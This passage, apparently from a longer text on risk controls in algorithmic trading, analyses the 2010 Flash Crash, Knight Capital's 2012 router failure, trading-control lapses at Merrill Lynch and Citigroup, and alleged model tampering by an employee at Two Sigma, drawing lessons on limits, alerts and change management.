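The exchange operator, CME Group (2010), objected to the regulators' staff report the day after it was dated. It pointed out that the program's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. The program made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. CME had an interest in defending its market and reputation, but nobody disputes these figures.

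The figures for the program's share of volume are weaker evidence than they look. The program sold 9% of the *previous* minute's volume, so its share drops below 9% whenever volume is climbing. In the first minute of the ten-trade case above, it makes only 4.7% of the trades. Volume is also the wrong comparison if the same contracts keep changing hands. Kirilenko and colleagues found that between 2:32 and 2:45, longer-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought. The program's sales of 35,000 contracts were about as large as that gap. Without them, other investors' orders might have roughly balanced, although those investors would have behaved differently if the price had not fallen.

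Berman replied to the critics that the order had changed what other traders did after a delay of several minutes, so its individual sales did not have to coincide with each drop in price. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) compared price falls in crashes with the falls predicted from the amounts sold. They found the 2010 drop somewhat larger than predicted and suggested that overly rapid selling may have made it worse. That fits the regulators' account, but the two findings are not fully independent, because the regulators had drawn on an early version of the study of high-frequency traders, which Kyle co-wrote.

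High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the link between these traders' positions and price changes during the fall did not differ significantly from the previous three days. But their usual behaviour did not do much to stabilise prices. Market makers tended to buy as the price fell, while high-frequency traders tended to sell. On ordinary days, high-frequency traders made about 34% of all sales that filled waiting buy orders, but 55% of the last such sales before the price dropped a step. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of others.

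Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets. A large seller of E-minis can normally draw on buyers of SPY and of individual shares, because arbitrageurs connect the markets. If that connection fails, the seller has only the buyers in one market. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that prices for the same shares drifted apart between exchanges just before the crash, and that the first shares to show this were the first to fall. When the gap between the E-mini and SPY was widest, a trader could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than the price at which SPY could be sold. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the breakdown cost the large seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or about 2% to 6% of the order. Their paper, *The Flash Crash* (2019), calls the evidence for this explanation suggestive. This explanation and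 the regulators' account could both be true, since fast selling does more damage when the seller can reach fewer buyers.

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, on US charges that included spoofing the E-mini market with large sell orders he did not intend to complete. Prosecutors said this had contributed to the crash. CME Group (2015) repeated that the futures market had not caused the crash and added that regulators agreed. That is a generous reading of the regulators' joint report, whose account of the crash begins with a sale of futures.

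Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and was to surrender nearly $13 million (Morris, 2016). He had originally faced 22 counts. After he helped the government identify other market cheats, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He had already spent four months in a London jail.

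Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing, but his plea does not settle what caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues examined the E-mini order book millisecond by millisecond and found a heavy build-up of sell orders in the hour before the crash, consistent with his spoofing. But these orders were far from the current price, and imbalances at that distance had almost no relationship with later price moves. They thought it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, though they could not rule out that some algorithms had reacted to the distant orders. His spoofing is the least supported of all the explanations, and the best supported is a very large sale with no limit on price or speed, in a market that was already short of buyers.

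It is also uncertain how much the five-second pause helped. The recovery began almost immediately afterwards, and CME credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. But Aldrich and colleagues found that public reports of SPY trades had been running up to 90 seconds late, and that the system began marking them as late at about the time of the pause. Traders may have come back because they could trust the data again. The researchers called this idea preliminary, and most of the firms Berman's team interviewed used direct data from the exchanges rather than the public reports.

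### Price bands, market-wide halts and the seller's own program

Regulators first tried pausing trading in individual shares. Under a 2010 pilot described in PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, trading in an S&P 500 share stopped for five minutes if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. Some very bad trades could still happen before the pause began.

In 2013, US exchanges introduced price bands, called limit up-limit down, that block such trades in advance. For most large shares during the main part of the day, the bands are 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. If Accenture had averaged $40, nobody could have traded it below $38. If the lowest asking price stays at the lower band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The bands move with the average, so the price can still fall a long way in steps, but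 it can't go from $40 to a cent in three minutes.

Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all US shares. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close triggers a 15-minute halt, a 13% fall triggers another, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The first two levels apply only before 3:25 pm. On 6 May 2010 the broad indices fell to 9–10% below their opening levels, so today's 7% breaker would probably have stopped trading near the day's low. That breaker halted trading four times in March 2020.

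Berman warned that price bands treat "only the symptom". They act after prices start to fall and do nothing about the order that may be pushing them down. CME noted that Waddell & Reed's orders entered the market in relatively small quantities and that nobody else knew the total. Neither a limit on the size of each order nor a price collar that moved with the market would have stopped them. After a halt, the same program can start again with the same 9% setting. If it also counts contracts traded in the reopening auction, it may begin with a burst of selling. A market-wide switch for AI agents, which some people have proposed, would leave a similar problem once the agents were switched back on.

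The missing limits belonged in the program itself, whatever other limits a firm places on its traders. The company could have set a lowest acceptable price, or a maximum of 1,000 contracts a minute, which would have spread the sale over at least 75 minutes. Either limit would have left the company exposed for longer if the market had kept falling, the risk it was selling futures to avoid. An exchange that can't see a client's full order can't decide for the client whether to accept that exposure.

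## Knight Capital, 1 August 2012: old code reactivated by a faulty update

On 1 August 2012, a system at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, made trades that nobody there had asked for, unlike the selling program of May 2010, which had followed its user's instructions. In the first 45 minutes of trading, Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and the firm lost over $460 million on the shares it ended up with.

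Knight carried out orders for retail brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E*Trade, and took part in about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The most detailed account of the failure is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### The function left in the router

Knight's router, SMARS, ran on eight servers. It received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm's system and sent each one to exchanges as one or more "child" orders. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003, but left the code on the servers, where an order could still activate it.

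A counter added up the shares traded for each parent order, and Power Peg stopped sending child orders once the total reached the parent order's size. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code to use it in another application. This left Power Peg without a working counter, and Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch a program to attract more orders from private investors. Knight wrote new router code for the program and intended to delete Power Peg at the same time. To mark orders for the program, Knight's developers reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg.

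From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. What happened to an order now depended on which server received it:

| Code on the server | Order without the flag | Order with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| New (seven servers) | Normal handling | Handling for the exchange's new program |
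| Old (one server) | Normal handling | Power Peg, with no working counter |

Knight's staged installation probably did not expose the fault, although installing software in stages usually limits the damage from a bug because it shows up on the first few machines. The exchange's program did not start until 1 August, so the servers probably received no flagged orders before then, and the server with the old code would have behaved just like the others.

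According to the SEC, a simple double-check could have found the missed server, and a retest in 2005 could have found the disabled counter. Knight could also have sent a flagged test order to each server, away from the live market, and checked that the router stopped once it had filled the order. That test would have exposed both mistakes even if nobody remembered the 2005 change. Using a new flag would also have helped, because the old code would not have started Power Peg in response to it.

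### From 212 orders to 4 million trades

Suppose a customer wanted 600 shares and the router sent child orders for 100 shares each. With a working counter, Power Peg would have stopped after six trades. Without one, it kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customer's order was complete but did not pass this information to the router.

Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks, or about 1.9 million shares for each of the 212 customer orders. It made roughly 19,000 trades per customer order, averaging about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of individual orders would probably have let most of Knight's orders through. Knight's price limit, set at 9.5% from the best market price, did not cover the customer orders because customers had sent them before the market opened, for the opening auction.

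Knight ran most of its checks on orders before they reached the router, when they were still correct. The SEC faulted the firm for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control could have stopped Knight from trading more shares for a customer than the customer ordered, whatever caused the extra orders.

By the end, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and was short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. These positions would have largely offset each other if the whole market had risen or fallen, but Knight's own trading had moved the prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading. Shares in Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14, according to *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012).

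Knight's losses seem to have come when it sold the overpriced shares back at lower prices (Popper, 2012, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*). The final loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion in combined positions. The exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, so Knight could not undo the rest (IEEE Spectrum, *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*).

### A change-management failure, not market drift

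Knight's failure was one of change management, the work of testing, installing and, if necessary, undoing changes to a system. Market drift did not cause it, because no trading strategy had gone out of date and the old server would have sent the same stream of unwanted orders in a calm or turbulent market.

Still, it resembles drift in one way, because a component was safe only under conditions that no longer existed. Power Peg was safe as long as its counter worked. Knight removed that protection in 2005, and from then on Power Peg was harmless only because no order carried its flag. Knight removed that protection too in 2012. The mean-reversion funds of 2007 likewise kept the same rules after the conditions they relied on, such as less competition and less borrowing by similar funds, had disappeared.

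A fund may need years of returns to discover that its market has changed, and it can't test for the change beforehand. Knight made both changes itself, on dates it knew, and could have tested each one before it affected a customer. However, to test the 2005 change properly, Knight had to know that an unused function, Power Peg, depended on the counter. Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have been safer than relying on someone to remember it.

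### 97 emails

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 am. Some customers had sent flagged orders for early trading, and from about 8:01 an internal system responded to these orders by sending automated emails to a group of employees. The emails mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled", and the system sent 97 of them before the market opened.

Nobody acted on the emails before the market opened or used them to find the fault afterwards. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Unlike a pop-up warning that a trader has to dismiss, the emails did not interrupt anyone or require an answer. The wording may not have helped either, since "disabled" sounds reassuring and an employee who had joined after 2003 might never have heard of Power Peg.

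In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), the web engineer John Allspaw cautions against reading too much into the 97 messages. Engineers everywhere receive automated messages that they take for background noise, and Knight's stand out only because people now know what followed. That is a fair defence of the employees but a weaker one of the firm, which could have assigned someone to read errors from the newly changed router on launch day. An employee who understood the message at 8:01 could have disconnected one server before the losses began.

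### The rollback that spread the fault

*Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) reports that, after trading began, some Knight employees and exchange officials sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers within minutes. Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) quotes a press report that exchange officials called at about 9:35 and that Knight's traders and supervisors struggled to find the fault.

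Knight's monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know a limit already to see that Knight had exceeded it. When trading was very busy, its figures were also late and inaccurate. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit didn't block orders. The account collected unmatched trades and other positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new positions had come from.

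Knight had no written procedure for such an incident and left its technology team to look for the cause while the router kept trading. The team suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers went back to the old code, so flagged orders activated Power Peg there too. If the router spread its orders evenly across the eight servers, the share of new flagged orders going to Power Peg rose from one in eight to all of them.

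Allspaw points out that returning to the last working version is a natural response to a bad update. The old version had worked in July, when no orders carried the flag. By 1 August some orders carried it, and removing the new code left the flag on them. To roll back safely, Knight would have had to stop accepting flagged orders first or to have tested the old code with them in advance. It could have disconnected the router without doing either, and the SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

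Other traders could not understand why nobody had used a kill switch. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that he would have been surprised if the faulty trading had lasted even a minute or two. According to the press report on Slashdot, the exchange called several times before deciding to shut Knight off.

### About $10 million a minute

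Knight Capital Group (2012), the parent company, reported a trading loss of $457.6 million, or $461.1 million with related costs. Dividing the trading loss by the 45 minutes gives the average:

$457.6 million / 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

Second-quarter accounts from Knight Capital Group (2012) show $364.8 million in cash at the end of June. At that rate, the loss would have equalled all of it after 36 minutes. Delays that seem short to a person were therefore very expensive:

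| Time until the orders stop | Loss at the average rate |
|---|---|
| 1 second | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | $10 million |
| 5 minutes (the exchange's first call) | $51 million |
| 30 minutes | $305 million |
| 45 minutes | $458 million |

The real losses built up less evenly than this. Knight realised them when it sold the shares, some of which Goldman Sachs agreed to buy at a discount. The trading also seems to have started slowly. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that volume on the New York Stock Exchange was only 12% above its recent average in the first minute, but six times greater at its peak at 9:58. Losses were therefore probably smaller in the first few minutes than the table shows, and larger later.

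If Knight lost money at a constant rate, almost nine-tenths of the loss came after the exchange's first call, and the slow start suggests that the true share was even higher. People at Knight noticed the problem, but a plan that relied on this would still have failed, because they also had to find out what was happening, decide what to do and have a quick way of doing it. Each extra minute cost around $10 million.

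Better-prepared firms can also be slow to respond. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, studied Tyler Capital, a London firm that trades with machine-learning models and took safety more seriously than the other firms they visited. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both of the undersea cables the firm used to monitor its US trading. Staff received an automatic alert and followed a prepared procedure, but took almost 30 minutes to use the kill switch. Trading was working normally, and Min and Borch think most firms would react much faster to a critical failure. Even so, they conclude that human procedures may need extensive automatic backup.

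An automatic limit could have stopped the router much earlier. Knight's combined positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, or about $2.5 million a second, which would have taken them past the account's $2 million limit in less than a second. A firm of Knight's size might find it impractical to block orders automatically at $2 million, since that could stop legitimate business several times a day. But even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds at the average pace. A 7% loss on $100 million is $7 million, and smaller positions would probably have moved prices less.

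Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012) reproduces a filing in which the company acknowledged "substantial doubt" about its ability to continue. On 6 August, a group of investors put in $400 million for stock convertible into about 73% of the company. One of them, the trading firm Getco, combined with Knight the following year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, about as much as the company had lost, on average, every 70 seconds during the malfunction.

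### How much Knight could have known

More broadly, Allspaw objects that the SEC compared Knight's conduct with SEC rules but did not explain the accident. In its order, the SEC doesn't say why Knight left Power Peg on the servers, which employees received the emails or what made removing the new code seem safe. Allspaw argues that words like "reasonable" and "adequate" are easy to apply after a disaster, and that the same controls would have looked adequate the day before. US electronic trading had no independent accident investigator like the one in aviation.

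This objection is somewhat persuasive for the findings on installing code. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that several of them resembled a separate regulation that the SEC had proposed but not yet adopted. The objection is weaker for the missing automatic limit. Since 2011, the US market access rule had required firms to have controls that block orders above preset financial limits, and one of Knight's trading groups already shut down some strategies automatically when they lost too much.

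Knight had had a smaller accident ten months earlier, in October 2011. It used test data for a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate live quotes. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a check of the test data to a list. These were sensible repairs to one system, but Knight did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders. Its compliance reviews confirmed that existing controls worked but did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In an SEC press release (2013), Daniel Hawke, who led the agency's market abuse unit, said that firms should ask what would happen if any component of any system malfunctioned.

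## Merrill Lynch, Citigroup and Two Sigma: settings and warnings that did not protect

Knight Capital had no automatic limit that could stop its router. The broker Merrill Lynch and the bank Citigroup had both limits and warnings, but still sent very large mistaken orders to the market. These protections only help if someone sets the limits at a useful level and reads the warnings. At the investment manager Two Sigma, the weak point was control over who could change the parameters of live trading models.

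### Merrill Lynch's limits

The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) reports that Merrill disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. Its orders had to pass four automatic checks, all of them hard blocks, before reaching an exchange. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a lawyer's summary of the case, lists the checks as limits on an order's number of shares, dollar value and price, plus a check for duplicates.

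For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill had set the limit at 5 million shares per order:

5,000,000 / 79,000 ≈ 63 days of normal trading

If a trader had meant to sell 4,000 shares and typed three extra zeros, the order would have passed this check. Some other trading strategies had limits as high as 25 million shares. After the SEC began investigating, Merrill cut those limits to 50,000.

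In the part of Merrill that served institutional customers, most orders faced a quantity limit of between 5 million and 25 million shares and a value limit of $250 million. The orders that caused trouble were far below these limits. In September 2012, a trader sent a customer's order for 200,000 shares of Tyco to the market all at once, although the customer wanted to trade over the course of the day, and the price rose 4% in under two seconds. In April 2013, Merrill used the wrong algorithm for a customer's order to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, and the price fell by more than 99% in under two seconds.

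The Tyco customer wanted to trade 200,000 shares over the day, and the mistake was trading them too fast. Lowering the limit on the whole order would therefore have been the wrong fix. A firm can instead set one limit for the customer's order and a much lower one for each child order sent to an exchange. This would block the single burst while letting the day-long trade go through in pieces.

Merrill's periodic reviews concluded that its controls were working as expected, but never considered whether limits that high were useful. The controls worked only in the narrow sense that a limit of 5 million shares would have stopped an order for 6 million. Markets Media's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million*, which reproduces the exchanges' announcement, reports that Merrill asked the exchanges to cancel trades as clear errors more than 200 times in 39 months, or about five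 times a month.

Those requests could have helped Merrill choose limits that stop mistakes without blocking too much legitimate business. A firm can test a proposed limit by counting how many of its past mistaken orders the limit would have stopped and how many good orders from a year of trading it would have blocked. Merrill paid $12.5 million to the SEC and $3 million to the exchanges without admitting or denying their findings.

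### Citigroup: 58 million in the wrong box

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. Two UK regulators later fined the firm, and each issued a *Final Notice* (2024). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises their safety.

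A spreadsheet tool for building the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered it directly in the order-entry system. The screen had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million, the intended dollar value, in the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket of 349 stocks came to $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

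The trader did check the size, but in a field that multiplied the number of units by the previous day's index price. The feed for that price was down, so the system used −1 instead, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value, and the trader might well have looked at one of them if the missing price had produced an error message instead of a plausible number.

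At 8:56 am the system displayed a box of warnings. The trader overrode all the soft ones, clicked "OK" on a final confirmation, and sent what was left of the basket to the firm's trading algorithms:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader intended | – | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
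| Rejected by the algorithm system (missing data, closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for trading | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | – | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks at order entry stopped any order in a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. The system also checked each order separately, so it removed only the 58 oversized ones and let the trader sell the rest. When a sixth of the orders in a basket exceed limits that high, the whole basket is almost certainly wrong, and cancelling all of it would be safer.

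The most important missing control was a hard block on the basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have prevented the incident. London did block orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but only if they went directly to exchanges. Orders that went through the firm's algorithms, as these did, faced only a soft warning at 30%. According to the FCA, the 95% block would have cancelled every order in the basket if it had applied.

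The trader had chosen a VWAP algorithm, which spread the sale over the rest of the day. In just under 14 minutes it sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what it had accepted. The algorithm's schedule probably prevented more selling than any of the limits did, although nobody had installed it as a safety control. The algorithm divided the orders according to historical trading volumes, so extra trading that morning would not by itself have made it sell faster, as happened with the selling program of May 2010.

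The algorithm traded about $100 million a minute on average, so it would have passed the intended $58 million after some 35 seconds. A broad index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

### Who noticed

The trader found the mistake at 9:07, while checking the desk's positions for another reason and seeing a large and growing short position in European shares where there should have been a long one. It took several attempts to cancel the orders, and the last ones stopped at 9:10:30. At the average pace, those three and a half minutes added about $350 million of sales.

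Citigroup had two teams that should have noticed sooner. The desk that normally watched orders from the firm's own traders was understaffed, with a job that had been open for a year. Because of planned leave, it had handed over at 8:48, eight minutes before the order, to a desk that normally looked after outside clients. The covering desk received 284 alerts within six seconds, each for an order above $25 million, and did not pass them on. When the market fell, its staff telephoned other desks and read the newswires to find out why, while also answering clients asking the same question.

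The other team monitored all of the firm's electronic trading for signs of disorder, but its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. In 2021 Citigroup's own assessment found weaknesses in all 11 areas that the PRA had asked about. The PRA acknowledged that Citigroup had fixed a significant majority of the problems its internal reviewers found before June 2022, but these fixes did not prevent this incident.

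### Seven hundred and eleven warnings

The warning box contained 711 messages and displayed 18 at a time, so the trader would have had to scroll through 40 screens to read them all. Sixty-five came from hard blocks and 646 were soft warnings. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down.

One of the soft warnings should have exposed the mistake at once. It applied to any basket worth more than $100 million in total, and this basket was worth 4,440 times that. But the warning and the trader's own check, which were supposed to back each other up, relied on the same price feed, and that feed was broken. The warning therefore read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" means the basket's total value), and it was at the bottom of the list.

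The confirmation box that followed did show the remaining total correctly, at about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK" anyway.

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings because nearly all earlier ones were harmless. Neither regulator establishes that this was the trader's reason, but the PRA describes an incident on the same desk in November 2020 that makes it plausible. A software update had wrongly applied price limits to some of the desk's orders. A pop-up about the limits appeared, and a trader closed it and sent the orders. The trader in that incident said such pop-ups appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

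Suppose a trader sees 20 warnings a day and makes one serious mistake a year. Over 250 working days that is 5,000 warnings, and only one matters. Reading each for ten seconds would take about 14 hours a year, which would be well worth doing to avoid a $48 million loss, but very few people would keep reading carefully after the first thousand false alarms. Knight's staff similarly ignored 97 emails that looked routine.

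Hard blocks avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's attention, but they can't entirely replace soft warnings. The $4 billion block that Citigroup added in London after the incident would stop a repeat of the $444 billion basket but would still let someone sell $2.9 billion of shares instead of $58 million, 50 times the intended amount. A much lower block would catch more of these mistakes, but it would also stop some large trades that clients want.

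For amounts in between, a firm needs warnings that people will read. One message with the basket's total value would have been more useful than 711 messages about its parts, and the system could have asked the trader to type the total before continuing. Firms can also learn from which warnings traders override. If traders dismiss a warning 99 times out of 100, its threshold is probably wrong. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors found that nobody checked whether overrides in this order-entry system were appropriate.

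The monitoring teams needed fewer and better alerts too, but filtering them one by one hid how big the problem was. Combining them would have worked better, for example into a single alert that one trader had just sent 284 large orders worth $189 billion. The covering desk's software did show that the orders came from the same desk and trader. Citigroup had known since May 2018 that its alerts needed to be ranked better. That month, staff who worked through alerts in sequence rather than by size missed one half of a pair of matching orders, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

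A lack of alerts can also mislead. In January 2021, Citigroup's technology staff switched off a check that another system already performed, and a software bug disabled several other checks with it. In May, the firm's router sent more than a million orders for a single stock, at about 600 a second. An exchange noticed before Citigroup did, because the firm's alerts came from one of the disabled checks. The PRA faulted Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. An end-to-end test might also have revealed what happened to a basket when the price feed was down.

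### Fixed limits and limits that move with the market

EU, US and UK rules require firms to have pre-trade controls, but people at each firm still have to choose the limits. A fixed limit, such as 50,000 shares, is easy to understand and test, but it doesn't account for the large differences in trading volume between stocks. About 3.3 million shares a day changed hands in Anadarko Petroleum, another stock that Merrill's orders disrupted. That was over 40 times the volume of the stock in the SEC's example.

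| Limit per order | Stock trading 79,000 shares a day | Stock trading 3.3 million shares a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million shares | 63 days' volume | 1.5 days' volume |
| 50,000 shares | 63% of a day's volume | 1.5% of a day's volume |
| 30% of average daily volume | 23,700 shares | 1 million shares |

Merrill's lower limit of 50,000 shares would still be loose for the small stock and would interfere with ordinary trading in the large one. A limit scaled to each stock's trading volume adjusts to both.

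But scaling the limit to daily volume would not have prevented the collapse in Anadarko's share price on 17 May 2013. With less than a minute of trading left, a Merrill trader entered a market order to sell 400,000 shares, about 12% of the average daily volume. Worried that part of it had got stuck, the trader entered another order for 150,000 with an aggressive algorithm. The price dropped from $90.24 to one cent. Together the orders came to about 16% of a normal day's volume, well within a 30% limit. But spread evenly over a 390-minute trading day, Anadarko's volume was only about 8,500 shares a minute, so the trader tried to sell more than an hour's worth in under a minute. This exaggerates the mismatch somewhat, because trading is usually busier near the close, but the limit needed to depend on time as well as size.

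A price collar blocking sales more than 5% below the last price would also have helped, by stopping Merrill's system at about $85.70. The exchanges found that some of Merrill's desks had missed the July 2011 deadline for such a control. The exchanges' own new price bands did not yet cover the last half-hour of the day, so they offered no protection either. The exchanges cancelled all trades at $87.56 or below.

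Price limits can also scale with volatility, which is how widely prices normally swing. If a stock usually moves 1% a day, a 5% move while an order is trading is a strong sign of trouble, but if the stock has started moving 4% a day, a 5% limit will suspend many good orders.

Citigroup faced this problem in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Its algorithm system suspended trading in a stock if the price had moved more than 5% since the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold to 15% because markets had become so volatile, and nobody reviewed it for 26 months. On 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold four days after the incident.

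This case partly supports limits that adapt, because an automatic limit tied to recent volatility would have tightened again when markets calmed down. It also supports the main objection to them, which is that they can loosen just when markets are disorderly. If a system measures volatility or volume over the last few minutes, a mistaken order can loosen its own limit by moving the price and creating extra trading.

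In the simplified ten-trade calculation of the 2010 Flash Crash, a limit of 10% of the previous minute's volume would have risen from about 1,100 contracts to 4,100 in nine minutes. The selling program took 9% of volume, so it would never have reached the limit.

Citigroup's evidence for the objection is indirect, because people loosened that threshold and no formula was involved. Still, the risk seems serious enough to justify combining the two kinds of limit:

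limit = the lower of (a fixed cap) and (30% × average daily volume over the past 20 days)

The 20-day average limits the effect of a single unusual day, rising by only 20% if that day's volume is five times the normal level. The fixed cap applies however busy the market gets. A firm could also let its limits tighten automatically but require a person to approve any loosening and set a date for it to end. If Citigroup's 15% threshold had expired after three months, someone would have had to review it in June 2020.

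In a real crisis, slow-moving limits will block some legitimate orders from clients who urgently need to trade, and staff will be under pressure to raise the limits. That is a reason to decide beforehand who may raise them.

### Who may change a setting

Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup traders made about 985 changes to the maximum size limits in a system that quoted prices to clients, without the approval the firm's policy required. Only 31 of the changes were increases, and the traders hadn't known they needed approval. The PRA treated this as a failure to follow policy and did not suggest that anyone had bad intentions.

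The allegations at Two Sigma are much more serious. The firm decides what to buy and sell for clients using models that forecast how securities will perform. Prosecutors allege in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) that an employee, Jian Wu, built models, got them approved and released, and then secretly changed their parameters. In a parallel civil case, the SEC alleges that he changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025).

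Wu could do this because Two Sigma's approval process did not protect a model's parameters after approval. In January 2025 the SEC had settled a case against the firm for $90 million in penalties. The SEC found that modelers could write directly to a database that held live models' parameters. Employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019, but Two Sigma did not address it until August 2023. If the SEC's dates are right, the firm had about two and a half years to fix the problem before Wu's first change.

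The SEC alleges that the changes made Wu's models effectively copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, while Wu presented them as original. An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose a firm averages the forecasts of three models for a share and buys in proportion to the result:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As approved | +0.6% | −0.3% | 0.0% | +0.1% |
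| After C copies A | +0.6% | −0.3% | +0.6% | +0.3% |

The firm now buys three times as many shares, although it has learned nothing new about the company. It has counted one model twice but believes two independent models agree. The orders may be well within every limit on size and price, so pre-trade controls would not flag them. Monitoring profits might not reveal the problem either, because copying a good model can produce good results.

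According to the SEC, the changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended and cost certain clients at least $165 million, which the firm repaid. Prosecutors say the scheme inflated Wu's pay for one year to about $23 million. Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reported that the scheme began to fail in 2023, when colleagues noticed that Wu's models were more closely correlated with other models than they expected. Wu then allegedly changed the parameters again to hide what he had done.

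A simpler check could have found the changes much earlier. Each day, a firm can compare every live parameter with its approved value and raise an alarm if any differ. Nobody has to judge whether the new value is better or wait for the returns to show it. The check only works if the modelers cannot edit the approved copy. The firm also needs a quick way to approve urgent changes, or people will look for ways around the check.

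That comparison would not expose a model that was misleading from the start. Prosecutors also allege that Wu tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release. To guard against this, someone other than the developer has to choose the test data and run the test, especially if the developer's bonus depends on the result.

These remain allegations, and Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges in September 2025. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) reports that Wu, in a filing, blamed the firm's inadequate controls on a long feud between its two founders. The SEC's findings against Two Sigma support his complaint about controls, but weak controls would not excuse the conduct prosecutors describe. Two Sigma cancelled $8 million of Wu's performance grants for 2021 and 2022, but by the time of the charges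 it had not recovered the $17.8 million in cash bonuses it paid him for those years.

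## Why a language model can answer the same question differently

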